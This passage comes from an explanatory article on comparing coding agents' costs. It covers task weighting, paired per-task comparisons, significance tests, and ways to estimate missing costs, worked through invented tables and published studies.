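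When each benchmark gets the same weight, those with more expensive tasks have more influence on the average. Terminal-Bench accounts for two thirds of C's average because its tasks cost the most. *Choosing the Right Mean*, a textbook supplement on computer performance, describes weighting programs so that each takes up the same amount of time on a chosen computer. For agents, this would mean choosing a mix of tasks on which one agent, say A, spends the same amount on each benchmark. C is 6 percent cheaper on that mix. But the mix contains three terminal tasks and twelve questions about code for every four FrontierCode tasks, so it suits only a buyer who mostly asks questions.

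There is a good argument for weighting groups of tasks equally when the group sizes are arbitrary. In *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice*, Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan (2026) combined 2,487 tasks from five benchmarks, of which 1,401 (56 percent) came from FEA-Bench. They caution that FEA-Bench influences their pooled results more than the other benchmarks do. Its share is so large because of how many suitable tasks its designers collected, which has little to do with how often developers do that kind of work.

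Yoo, Lee and colleagues, in *Hierarchical Means*, made this argument about processor benchmarks. A benchmark built by merging older ones may contain several programs that behave almost identically. If two similar programs both run faster with a larger cache, the score counts that benefit twice. Yoo and colleagues therefore propose grouping programs by measured behaviour, averaging within each group and then averaging the groups. They accept that some repetition is natural, since it may reflect how often users run similar programs. In that case, weighting the groups equally would give common work too little weight.

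Yoo and colleagues consider their method more objective than weights chosen by hand. But they found that the groups depend heavily on how researchers describe the programs' behaviour, so the method still involves a choice. Artificial Analysis groups tasks by the benchmark they came from, which is simpler but doesn't ensure that similar tasks end up together.

### Who should choose the weights

Smith's answer in 1988 was that the weights should match the work a computer will do. Each benchmark program stands for one kind of work, and its weight is the fraction of the workload that it represents. For agents, with mean costs c₁ to cₖ on k kinds of task and weights w₁ to wₖ that add up to 1, the weighted cost is

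w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ

The weight given to each kind of task can change which agent is cheaper. In the original invented table, C costs an average of 49 cents less than A on tasks 1 to 4 and $6.50 more on tasks 5 and 6. C is therefore cheaper per attempt for any buyer with fewer than about 7 percent of tasks like the last two. In the table a third of the tasks are like that, so A has a much lower mean cost, which would mislead a buyer with almost all small jobs.

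Some companies build a benchmark from their own code. Gaba, Mathur and colleagues explain in *Benchmarking Coding Agents on Databricks' Multi-Million Line Codebase* that public results were unrepresentative of the company's code, which uses more than ten languages. In the company's logs, about a quarter of the tasks its engineers gave to agents were of low complexity and about 60 percent were of medium complexity. The benchmark uses past code changes with the original tests, checked by hand. Claude Sonnet 5 cost $2.09 per task and Claude Opus 4.8 cost $1.94. Sonnet was about 1.7 times cheaper per token but used 1.9 times as many tokens.

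However, a private benchmark isn't automatically a fair sample of a company's work. Databricks kept only changes that had good tests and were confined to a few modules. Both filters make grading easier, but they leave out sprawling changes, which may be among the most expensive. A company could compensate by giving more weight to the larger tasks it included, but reweighting can't measure the cost of a kind of task that the agents never attempted.

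A company's mix of tasks also changes over time. Pinna and colleagues compared early and late periods in their data and found that the share of new features in Claude Code's pull requests rose by 18.4 percentage points, while the share of documentation fell by 23.0. Claude Code had only 139 pull requests, so the exact figures are uncertain, but Devin and Copilot also shifted towards features, by 9.8 and 8.1 points. Weights based on last year's logs may therefore give a wrong estimate of next year's bill, particularly if developers give a better agent harder work.

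Everyone can check a fixed public mix, and nobody can adjust it after seeing the results. In the index example, the makers of A and C could each defend weights that put their own agent first. A fixed mix also lets readers follow costs over time, if the benchmarks stay the same. These are strong reasons for a public leaderboard to use one, since its operators can't know each reader's workload. But a buyer who knows roughly what work an agent will do should weight the tasks to match that work, even if the shares are only estimates.

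### Publishing costs by category

If a leaderboard publishes the mean cost and number of tasks in each category beside the overall figure, readers can apply their own weights. Artificial Analysis advises readers to check its chart of separate benchmarks as well as its index, because the best agent may depend on whether they need it to answer questions about code, change code or work in a terminal. According to OpenHands' *AI Coding Benchmarks Explained*, the company's index reports success, cost and running time separately for five areas of software work.

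Results for SWE Atlas, the source of the questions in Artificial Analysis's index, show how readers can use such figures, though they cover success rates and not costs. Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026), in *SWE Atlas*, tested agents on three kinds of work:

| | Overall | Questions about code | Writing tests | Refactoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in Codex | 43.5% | 40.8% | 44.4% | 44.3% |
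| Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 41.9% | 40.3% | 38.5% | 48.6% |

GPT-5.4 leads overall, but a team that spends half its time on refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) and a quarter each on questions and test-writing would get a slightly higher success rate from Opus 4.7, at 44.0 against 43.4 percent. A gap that small could be noise, so such a team has no good reason to prefer GPT-5.4. The Artificial Analysis index uses only the questions, so it gives no weight to the suite's test-writing and refactoring tasks.

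Sometimes the task mix hardly affects a cost comparison. In a forum post titled *Should coding-agent benchmarks report task shape, not only aggregate Pass@1?*, the maintainer of a coding tool called Tura compares two effort settings on DeepSWE tasks. The higher setting cost 2.43 times as much as the lower one on 95 feature tasks and 2.53 times as much on seven bug fixes. These ratios are so close that almost any mix of the two task types would give a similar overall ratio. But seven tasks are too few to establish the ratio for bug fixes, and small categories will often have this problem.

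Tasks in the same category can also differ greatly. Shayanfar and colleagues measured how widely each task's reference solution was spread across the code, how much it added relative to what it removed, and how central the affected code was. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Gym Lite both consist mostly of bug fixes, but they differed on all three measures. A buyer can calculate the same measures for changes their company has already made and look for benchmark tasks that resemble them, which is safer than relying on a label such as "bug fix". The measures describe a finished change, so they can't help predict the cost of a request before work starts.

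## Comparing agents task by task

When two agents have attempted the same tasks, a different task mix can't explain the gap between their average costs. But the averages don't show whether one agent was slightly cheaper on every task or much cheaper on one. A paired comparison shows this because it compares the agents' costs on each task before summarising the differences.

### From matched tasks to an interval

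An evaluator first keeps only the shared tasks and averages any repeated attempts, so that each agent has one cost per task. The next step is to subtract or divide the two costs on every task. For agents A and B in the invented table, with costs in dollars, this gives:

| Task | Agent A | Agent B | A minus B | A divided by B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.30 | −0.10 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.35 | −0.05 | 0.86 |
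| 3 | 0.40 | 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 3.00 | −1.00 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 4.00 | 5.00 | −1.00 | 0.80 |
| 6 | 9.00 | 10.00 | −1.00 | 0.90 |

The mean difference is −$0.56, so A cost 56 cents less per task on average. The geometric mean of the ratios, which averages their logarithms, is about 0.75, so A typically cost a quarter less than B. The conclusion is the same whichever agent's costs are the denominator, as with Fleming and Wallace's processors.

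Resampling whole tasks, as in the earlier comparison of A and C, gives an interval. In the middle 95 percent of draws, A saves between 23 and 87 cents per task, and the typical ratio is between 0.69 and 0.83. Six tasks are too few for the exact limits to be reliable, but B isn't cheaper on any task, so it isn't cheaper in any draw.

### Why shared difficulty shrinks the error

Write X and Y for two agents' costs on a randomly chosen task. The variance of a cost is the square of its standard deviation, and the variance of the difference is

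Var(X − Y) = Var X + Var Y − 2Cov(X, Y)

The covariance, Cov(X, Y), is positive when tasks that are expensive for one agent tend to be expensive for the other. An unpaired comparison leaves out the covariance term, as if each agent had received its own random set of tasks.

For A and B, the two variances add up to 26.393, and subtracting twice the covariance, 26.157, leaves 0.236. Dividing by the number of tasks and taking the square root gives a standard error of $0.20 for the mean difference, compared with $2.10 without pairing. A gap of 56 cents is nearly three times the paired standard error but too small to detect with the unpaired one. An unpaired comparison would need more than 100 times as many tasks to be as precise.

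These invented costs match unusually well, but there is good evidence that real costs depend heavily on the task. In *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing*, agents solved the same 100 problems in four programming languages. The choice of problem explained 73 to 97 percent of the variance in output tokens, depending on the model. At those percentages, pairing would cut the standard error by about a half to five sixths. However, the study compared each model with itself across languages, and the costs of two different agents would probably match less closely from problem to problem.

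In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommends paired differences whenever two models have answered the same questions, because the same questions are usually hard for both and pairing adds precision without requiring more data. If two agents' costs have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference. (Miller reports a reduction of a third in a worked example, but the formula gives a half.) Miller also suggests reporting the correlation alongside each difference and its standard error.

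Pairing removes only some of the effects of task difficulty. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, point out that difficulty shared equally by all agents cancels out when they are compared on the same tasks with the same weights, but an agent's particular advantage on a task does not. The costs of agents A and C have a correlation of 0.98, yet pairing only reduces the standard error from $3.53 to $1.89. The same tasks are expensive for both agents, but C's costs rise much more steeply than A's.

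### The typical ratio and the total bill

A typically costs 75 percent as much as B, but its total bill is 83 percent of B's ($15.90 against $19.25). The ratio of the totals is also an average of the per-task ratios, but it weights each ratio by the amount B spent on that task:

total of A / total of B = (b₁r₁ + b₂r₂ + … + bₙrₙ) / (b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ)

Here bᵢ is B's cost on task i and rᵢ is A's cost divided by B's. Task 6 has just over half the weight, and A's advantage there is only 10 percent. In the geometric mean, task 6 counts as much as task 1.

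Significance tests also differ in whether they compare typical costs or total costs. Researchers often analyse paired costs with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size, ignoring their signs, and compares the rank sums for the tasks on which each agent was cheaper. C was cheaper than A on the four tasks with the smallest differences, whose ranks add up to 10, and A was cheaper on the other two, whose ranks add up to 11. These sums are nearly equal, so the test shows no sign of a difference, although C cost $11.05 more in total. The result would be the same if task 6 had cost C $2,000, because the test uses only the ranks.

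*When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* used this test to compare agents that had only a code-running tool with the same agents using their normal tools, on 100 SWE-bench tasks with three attempts each. For Codex, the restriction lowered the cost on 76 tasks and reduced the average by 19.9 percent, so both the typical cost and the total fell. For Claude Code, it lowered the cost on 44 tasks but raised the average by 14.4 percent, with one task costing $2.33 more. The p-value was 0.12, which is weak evidence of a difference on typical tasks and little evidence about the average.

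### Forty-nine tickets from one project

Paired costs can show where a gap comes from. Dolezal (2026), in *How 20 Vercel AI SDK tickets drove the agent cost gap*, gave the same 49 tickets from an open-source project to Claude Code with Opus 5.5 and to Codex with GPT 6.1 Sol. Each ticket matched a pull request in the project's history. Dolezal grouped the tickets by how much of the codebase someone would need to understand to make the change:

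| Scope | Tickets | Claude Code | Codex | Codex / Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9 | $2.70 | $3.45 | 1.28 |
| Middle | 20 | $9.34 | $9.58 | 1.02 |
| High | 20 | $31.96 | $14.26 | 0.45 |
| All | 49 | $44.00 | $27.29 | 0.62 |

The whole gap comes from the 20 high-scope tickets. Codex cost $17.70 less on those and about $1 more on the other 29. A team with mostly small tickets would therefore have no reason to expect Codex to save money, even though its total cost was 38 percent lower.

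The median of the 49 ratios was 0.83, much closer to 1 than the ratio of the totals, because Codex saved most on the tickets that were expensive for Claude Code. Codex was cheaper on 17 of the 20 high-scope tickets, so the pattern doesn't depend on one or two outliers, but two tickets account for 36 percent of the total gap. One, a security fix, cost $3.43 with Claude Code and $0.39 with Codex, and the other cost $4.23 with Claude Code and $1.26 with Codex.

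Opus 5.5, one of the two models being compared, sorted the tickets by scope, which could have biased the comparison. This is less of a concern because Dolezal also split the tickets into thirds by lines of code added and found a similar pattern, with ratios of 1.18, 0.79 and 0.45 from the smallest changes to the largest.

A better reason for caution is that each agent attempted each ticket only once. Another is that Dolezal works for Dosu, which sells products for teams that use coding agents, and estimated the costs with Dosu's own log analyser. Charges for writing to the cache make up 43 percent of Claude Code's estimated cost, while Codex's logs recorded no cache writes. Dolezal calculates that the missing charges would add at most $1.86 to Codex's total, too little to close the gap.

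The most serious limitation is that nobody checked whether the code was correct. If Codex's cheaper attempts at the large tickets failed more often, some of the apparent saving would come from unfinished work.

### Splitting the bill by who solved what

To deal with that problem, an evaluator can sort the shared tasks by outcome and report both agents' spending in each group. For A and B, the table looks like this:

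| Outcome | Tasks | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both solved | 3 | $0.90 | $1.25 |
| Only A solved | 2 | $6.00 | $8.00 |
| Only B solved | 0 | – | – |
| Neither solved | 1 | $9.00 | $10.00 |
| All shared tasks | 6 | $15.90 | $19.25 |

Agent A cost less than agent B in every group that contains tasks, and B solved no task that A failed to solve. Readers can also calculate most of the usual headline figures from this table, including spend per solution.

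The table for A and C is more interesting:

| Outcome | Tasks | Agent A | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both solved | 4 | $2.90 | $0.95 |
| Only A solved | 1 | $4.00 | $6.00 |
| Only C solved | 0 | – | – |
| Neither solved | 1 | $9.00 | $20.00 |
| All shared tasks | 6 | $15.90 | $26.95 |

C costs a third as much as A on tasks where both agents succeed, but more than twice as much on tasks where both fail. This explains why C did so well under a $3 cost cap. The evaluator should state any cap they used beside the table.

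The first row compares the price of the same finished work, but tasks that both agents solve are usually the easier ones. In this table they cover 18 percent of A's spending and less than 4 percent of C's. The study of the code-running tool shows the same effect in real data. On the 49 tasks that Claude Code usually solved with every set of tools, the restriction raised its average cost by 4.1 percent, compared with 14.4 percent on all 100. Most of the extra cost came from tasks where at least some attempts failed. For Codex, the saving shrank less, from 19.9 to 15.5 percent.

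The set of tasks that every agent solved also shrinks as agents join the comparison. If each agent solved 70 percent of the tasks and their successes were independent, two agents would have 49 percent of the tasks in common and five would have 17 percent. Real agents have more in common than that because they tend to fail the same hard tasks, but adding an agent can never enlarge the set. A leaderboard with many agents should therefore compare each pair in a separate table. Ten agents form 45 pairs, so it is more practical to publish the full cost table and let readers make the comparisons.

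### When a difference in success is unresolved

A cheaper agent is better value only if it solves about as many tasks. McNemar's test compares the "only A" and "only B" rows, which contain all the evidence on which agent solves more. If both agents were equally likely to succeed, each task that only one of them solved would be like a fair coin toss. The test calculates how often such tosses would produce a split at least as uneven as the recorded one.

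A solved tasks 4 and 5, which B failed, and B solved no task that A failed. If the two agents were equally likely to succeed, both of these tasks would favour the same agent half the time, so the p-value is 0.5. These six tasks aren't enough to show that A succeeds more often than B, even though A was cheaper on all six.

If m tasks separate two agents and all of them favour the same one, the p-value is

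p = 2 × (1/2)^m

Five such tasks give a p-value of 0.063 and six give 0.031, so a result below the usual threshold of 0.05 needs at least six. The smallest gap in success rates that the test can detect on a benchmark with n shared tasks is therefore 6/n.

Srinivasan and Menzies applied the test to the 34 runs with 48 shared SWE-bench tasks, where this floor is 12.5 percentage points. The runs form 561 pairs, and testing that many would produce some false positives by chance, so they applied a correction that limits the expected share of false positives among the reported differences. The test left 225 pairs, or 40 percent, unresolved.

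One of those pairs is the $170.78 leader and the $34.16 run that scored 14.6 points lower. That gap is above the floor, but the floor was calculated as if every disagreement favoured the same agent. On 48 tasks, 14.6 points is a net lead of seven tasks. If the leader had solved seven tasks that the cheaper run missed, and the cheaper run had solved none that the leader missed, the p-value before correction would be 0.016. If the split were nine to two, the net lead would be the same but the p-value would be 0.065.

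Smaller benchmarks can be even less informative. AssistantBench, which measures general tool use, has 33 tasks and a floor of 18.2 points, but its best and worst runs are only 15.2 points apart, so no pair of runs could pass the test.

However, the agents in most unresolved pairs could still differ by enough to matter. To check for near-equality, Srinivasan and Menzies calculated a 90 percent interval for the gap in each SWE-bench pair. The interval stayed within 10 points of zero in only 4.8 percent of pairs. Their simulations suggest that, with 48 tasks, a real gap would have to be 20.7 points to be detected 80 percent of the time, even without the correction.

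An unresolved lead can still inform a buyer's choice. The leader's seven extra solutions cost $136.62, or about $19.50 each. If a solved issue is worth $50, the available evidence weakly favours the more expensive agent. A buyer would be sensible to run a trial on more tasks before committing to a large bill.

### Swapping the harness and running it again

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three harnesses: Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness that gives the model a single command-line tool. They also reran many of the combinations with nothing changed, to see how much the results varied by chance. All seven models attempted the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and four also attempted 447 others. The table gives the mean cost per attempt, with two figures where Liu and Han report two runs separately:

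| Model and tasks | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code | Highest / lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash, hard | ¥0.56, ¥0.52 | ¥0.97, ¥1.06 | ¥1.81, ¥2.09 | 3.2, 4.0 |
| HY4-Preview, hard | ¥2.41, ¥1.63 | ¥4.13, ¥3.20 | ¥2.86, ¥2.42 | 1.7, 2.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, hard | ¥0.66 | ¥1.02 | ¥0.98 | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, hard | ¥0.41 | ¥0.35 | ¥0.31 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, others | ¥0.147 | ¥0.148 | ¥0.143 | 1.03 |
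| Claude Opus 5.5, hard | $0.39 | $0.39 | $0.42 | 1.08 |

*A coding agent's harness can triple its cost* (Dickson, 2026) covered an earlier version of the study, which tested five models and found cost differences of up to threefold. In the newer results, "three to four times" is accurate for one model and far too high for most of the others. No harness is always the cheapest. OpenCode cost the least with GLM-5.3-Flash but the most with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks. On the other 447 tasks, the three harnesses cost almost the same with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

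Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool definitions with every step, OpenCode 7,000 and mini-SWE-agent 800. A harness that adds few tokens per step can still be expensive if the model takes more steps. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent cost slightly more than Claude Code and took 141 steps per attempt, compared with 104 for Claude Code.

With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code cost much more than OpenCode but was little or no more successful. Over two runs, Claude Code passed 41 of 90 attempts and OpenCode passed 36, a difference that could easily be chance. Claude Code cost ¥4.28 per solution and OpenCode ¥1.36. Even if the five extra passes reflected a real advantage, they would have cost about ¥25 each.

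Liu and Han have evidence that Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent succeed at nearly the same rate, which is a stronger result than failing to detect a difference. Averaged over the four models run on the larger set, their success rates differed by 0.2 points (90 percent interval −0.9 to 1.2). But the harness did matter for some models. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two on the larger set, apparently because it doesn't prompt the model to continue when a response reaches the length limit.

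The reruns show that a single run can mislead. On the hard tasks, changing the harness reversed the outcome of 13 percent of tasks in the median comparison, the same as running one harness twice. Changing the model reversed 26 percent. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, the best and worst harnesses were at most 0.2 points apart at first. When Liu and Han repeated the test, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 3.4 points, with a corrected p-value of 0.024. Over both runs, the gap between those two was 1.8 points and not significant.

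Liu and Han give intervals for success rates but not for cost ratios, so the reruns are the main check on the costs. The order of the harnesses stayed the same in the reruns for GLM-5.3-Flash and HY4-Preview, which is reassuring for those two models.

### More attempts or more tasks

Two kinds of chance variation affect a paired comparison. The real difference between the agents varies from task to task, and the cost of each attempt varies from run to run. If T is the variance of the real differences, R is the average run-to-run variance of a single difference, and each agent makes K attempts at each of n tasks, the variance of the mean difference is

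(T + R/K) / n

Extra attempts at each task reduce only the run-to-run variation, while extra tasks also reduce the variation between tasks. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that run-to-run variation is usually the larger of the two when researchers compare language models' scores on the same questions. On a coding test with 164 questions, two typical models had to differ by 11 points for an unpaired comparison to detect the difference. Pairing the scores by question lowered this to 8 points, and also averaging each model's scores over many attempts lowered it to between 2 and 4.

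Those figures are for scores, and costs may behave differently. But twofold cost differences between attempts are normal, so repeats should help with costs too. In the invented table, B costs at most 1.5 times as much as A on any task, so a rerun could reverse any one of those differences. The comparison is convincing only because B costs more on all six tasks.

Running a few tasks many times is a poor substitute for running more tasks. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* reports 4,644 valid runs but evaluates its main findings on only eight held-out tasks. It properly resamples tasks rather than runs, but no number of runs on those eight tasks can show how the agents would do on a different kind of task. Comparing agents on a single task may also take many runs. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimate that resolving the quality differences they saw on their flight-delay task would take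 between 39 and 113 runs of each agent. When they compared agents using only three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead between 28 and 44 percent of the time.

### Tasks from the same repository

The formula above also assumes that the tasks are independent, which tasks from one repository may not be. If each repository supplies m tasks and the differences within a repository have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the mean difference grows by a factor of

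1 + (m − 1)ρ

If each repository supplies 25 tasks whose results have a correlation of only 0.1, the variance of the mean is 3.4 times what it would be for independent tasks. 50 tasks then give about as much information as 15 independent ones. Miller found that accounting for such correlation roughly tripled the standard errors on a reading test in which many questions shared a passage.

The usual remedy is to resample whole groups. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) tests models with several paraphrases of each question, and resamples questions with their paraphrases kept together. An evaluator of coding agents can do the same with repositories if there are enough of them. Half of the 100 SWE-bench tasks in the study of the code-running tool come from two repositories, Django and Sphinx. All 49 of Dolezal's tickets come from one repository,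 so resampling the tickets can't show whether the cost gap would appear in another codebase.

Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, warns that an agent can lead on the tasks from one repository and lose on the full benchmark. Huang replayed public results to see how much of a benchmark an evaluator must run to reliably tell which of two agents succeeds more often on the whole. Partial runs had to include tasks from every repository, roughly in proportion. On SWE-bench Verified, the evaluator needed to run 90 percent of the tasks. On SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the benchmark, checking only whether one agent was ahead by more than 5 or 10 points took fewer tasks than a strict ranking.

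## Estimating costs when agents share only some tasks

A paired comparison needs both agents' costs on the same tasks. If some costs are missing, the best remedy is to run the missing attempts, but that can be too expensive. For example, *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) puts the cost of running the full benchmark with GPT-6 Astra at about $30,581. The provider may also have withdrawn the model. In either case, an evaluator has to estimate the missing costs, or at least work out how much they could affect the comparison.

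Suppose the invented table had lost half of its entries for agents B and C:

| Task | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | – | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.30 | – | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.40 | – | 0.20 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 3.00 | – |
| 5 | 4.00 | 5.00 | – |
| 6 | 9.00 | 10.00 | – |

C spent 40 percent more than B in the complete table, but C looks 40 times cheaper in the recorded costs, which average $0.15 for C and $6.00 for B.

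### Bounds

The most cautious method is to replace each missing cost with its lowest plausible value, add up each agent's total, then repeat with the highest plausible values. If one agent's highest total is below another's lowest, the ranking holds for any plausible values of the missing costs.

An attempt can't cost less than zero. B spent $18.00 on three tasks, which is more than A spent on all six ($15.90), so A is cheaper than B even if B's other attempts were free. But if every attempt had a $20 cap, C's total could be anywhere from $0.45 to $60.45, and C could rank first or last.

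The method assumes only that the limits are right, but limits that are too narrow can give the wrong answer. C cost $11.05 more than A in total, even though it cost half as much on all three tasks they share. An evaluator who assumed from those three tasks that C never costs more than A would put C's total at $15.45 at most and wrongly conclude that C was certain to be cheaper.

Bounds can also show how extreme the missing costs would have to be to reverse a result. *DFAH-Bench* (2026), a study of financial agents, has no usable cost for 33 of its 1,080 runs. One of its comparisons covers 77 of 90 pairs of runs, in which the cheaper setup saved an average of $0.0043 per pair. To cancel that saving, the other setup would have to be cheaper by an average of about $0.026, six times as much, in the 13 missing pairs. That would require the missing runs to be very different from the rest.

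*Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) checked whether a difference in spending caps affected how coding agents ranked by cost. On Terminal-Bench 1.1, the study's own agent, SPELL, had a $5 cap per task and Codex CLI had none. SPELL never reached the cap, but Codex exceeded $5 on one or two of the 80 tasks at each effort setting, with one attempt costing $12.66. Counting those Codex attempts as exactly $5 didn't change the cost order of any two agents.

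### Standardising by difficulty

Direct standardisation estimates each agent's average cost on the same mix of tasks. Epidemiologists use it to compare death rates in countries with different age structures. For agents, the evaluator sorts the tasks into difficulty groups, averages each agent's costs within each group, and combines those averages using the same group weights for every agent.

Call tasks 1 to 3 small and tasks 4 to 6 large, and give each group half the weight. The method fails at once on the incomplete table, because B has no small tasks and C has no large ones. Suppose the evaluator pays for one more attempt by each agent, B on task 3 and C on task 4:

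| | Small tasks | Large tasks | Standardised mean | True mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | $0.30 | $5.00 | $2.65 | $2.65 |
| Agent B | $0.60 (one task) | $6.00 | $3.30 | $3.21 |
| Agent C | $0.15 | $0.50 (one task) | $0.33 | $4.49 |

The estimate for B is good, but the one for C is far too low. Standardisation assumes that the tasks an agent attempted in a group cost about as much as the ones it didn't, but task 4 is by far the cheapest large task for C. Choosing the extra task at random would make the estimate right on average, but any single estimate could still be badly wrong, since it would be $0.33, $3.08 or $10.08 depending on the task.

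Narrower groups would help, but they are more likely to leave an agent with no attempts in one of them. It is also hard to find groups that suit every agent, because human estimates of difficulty predict token use poorly and pass rates depend on the agent. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) tested Claude and Codex on 15 of the same tasks. On six of them, one agent sometimes passed while the other always passed or always failed. On one of those six, Claude passed four of nine attempts and Codex passed none, so groups based on one agent's results may not suit the other.

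Bai and colleagues report average input tokens for each model in each difficulty group, the kind of data standardisation needs. But all their models attempted the same tasks, so there were no differences in task mix to correct for. Standardisation of agent costs is still mostly a method borrowed from other fields.

### A model with agent and task effects

Economists have a similar problem when they compare price levels between countries, because shops in different countries don't all sell the same goods. Summers (1973), in *International Price Comparisons Based Upon Incomplete Data*, asked what arithmetic would give a meaningful comparison from a price table with gaps. The answer became known as the country-product-dummy method. It treats each price as a country's general price level multiplied by a typical price for the product, with some random variation. ("Dummy" is the statistical term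 for a variable that marks which country or product a price belongs to.)

With agents in place of countries and tasks in place of products, the model is

log(cost) = agent effect + task effect + error

The evaluator fits the model to the observed costs by choosing the task and agent effects that minimise the sum of squared errors. The evaluator must fix one agent's effect at zero as a reference point. Each other agent's effect is the average of its log cost minus the task effect, over the tasks it attempted. Each task effect is the average of the log cost minus the agent effect, over the agents that attempted it. A computer can solve these equations together.

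The model assumes that the ratio between two agents' costs is the same on every task, apart from random variation. If every agent has a cost for every task, the estimated ratio equals the ratio of the agents' geometric mean costs. *The Country-Product-Dummy Method* (Rao, 2004) shows this for prices.

In the incomplete table, B and C share no task, but A links them:

| Comparison | Shared tasks | Cost ratios | Geometric mean |
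|---|---|---|---|
| B divided by A | 4, 5, 6 | 1.50, 1.25, 1.11 | 1.28 |
| C divided by A | 1, 2, 3 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 |

Dividing 0.50 by 1.28 gives 0.39, so the model estimates that C costs 39 percent as much as B. It also estimates B's missing costs as 1.28 times A's, which brings B's total to $19.15, close to the true $19.25. It estimates C's missing costs as half of A's, which brings C's total to $7.95, far below the true $26.95.

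Filling the gaps this way adds no information. Rao proves that refitting the model to the filled table gives the same effects as before, so a leaderboard that looks complete may be based on very few measured costs.

Predictions in dollars need one more correction, because the model predicts a geometric mean. If the errors are normally distributed on the log scale, with a standard deviation equivalent to a factor of two, the ordinary mean is 27 percent higher than the prediction.

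### Why the links must connect

Rao shows that the model has a unique solution only if shared tasks connect all the agents, directly or through other agents. Without A, the table would split into two unconnected parts. An evaluator could then double B's agent effect and halve the effects of tasks 4 to 6, both in dollar terms, without changing how well the model fits B's costs. The data would therefore be compatible with any ratio between B and C.

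Some comparisons can be imprecise even in a connected table. Comparing B and C through A combines the errors of two comparisons. If all the costs are equally noisy and the errors are independent, the variance is twice that of a direct comparison on three shared tasks. Each further comparison in a chain adds more variance.

Diewert (2025), in *Basic Heading PPPs and the Lack of Matching Problem*, tested the method on real prices from the International Comparison Program, the World Bank's project for comparing price levels. In 2017, countries collected only 44.4 percent of the prices on the programme's list. For eggs, where only one of ten regional prices was missing, different methods gave nearly the same results. For wine, two of the 15 usable prices were missing, and estimates of Africa's price level ranged from about 12.5 to 16.5 South African rand to the US dollar. All the methods would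 have agreed if those two prices had been available.

In the jewellery, clocks and watches category, Asia and the group of mostly rich OECD countries had no product in common. The model still produced a figure, 9.17 Hong Kong dollars to the US dollar, because other regions had priced both the watches sold in Asia and the wedding rings sold in OECD countries. Diewert considers the results for this category more or less meaningless because the products are so different. The recommendation is to agree on a common list and price all of it everywhere. For agents, this would mean reserving a small set of tasks, from cheap to expensive, that every agent must attempt.

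### Cheap on some tasks only

The model fails for C because C is cheap on small tasks and expensive on large ones. The incomplete table doesn't show this, because C costs exactly half as much as A on every task they share. The model therefore fits C's observed costs perfectly, and the usual error calculation would make the estimate look very precise.

With enough data, an evaluator can fit a statistical model in which an agent's advantage varies between tasks. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) does this for 12 ways of specifying a coding task, estimating each specification's typical effect on cost and how much that effect varies between tasks. But the study had 2,700 runs, 15 for every combination of task, specification and effort setting. No statistical model can estimate how an agent behaves on large tasks if the agent has never attempted one.

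Leaving out the costs of failed attempts causes a similar error. If the evaluator had kept only the successful attempts in the original table, the model would estimate C's costs at 42 percent of A's. With the failures included, the figure rises to 69 percent, because the missing costs are the ones on which C did worst.

The difference in cost between failed and successful runs varies by benchmark. In *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks* (2026), failed runs cost 1.27 times as much as successful ones. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, GPT-6 Astra cost an average of $664 on tasks it didn't solve and $101 on those it did. Using the average for solved tasks to estimate the cost of unsolved ones would give a figure that is too low by a factor of more than six. Evaluators should therefore record what failures cost, even if they plan to publish only the cost of successes.

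The closest example of applying the model to agents' costs is *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing*, which fits programming-language and problem effects to output tokens, separately for each language model. Writing in OCaml took between 1.28 and 1.69 times as many tokens as writing in Python on the same problem. But the study ran every combination, so there were no missing values for the model to estimate.

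### Missing scores in benchmark rankings

More has been published on missing scores than on missing costs. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,324 scores from 179 AI models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs. Its method gives each model a number for capability and each benchmark two numbers, one for difficulty and one for how sharply scores rise with capability. The paper leaves out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, so that the rest are better connected through shared benchmarks.

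A single capability number doesn't capture specialisation, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. The estimate for agent C has the same kind of error, but errors in cost have no upper limit, unlike errors in a score out of 100.

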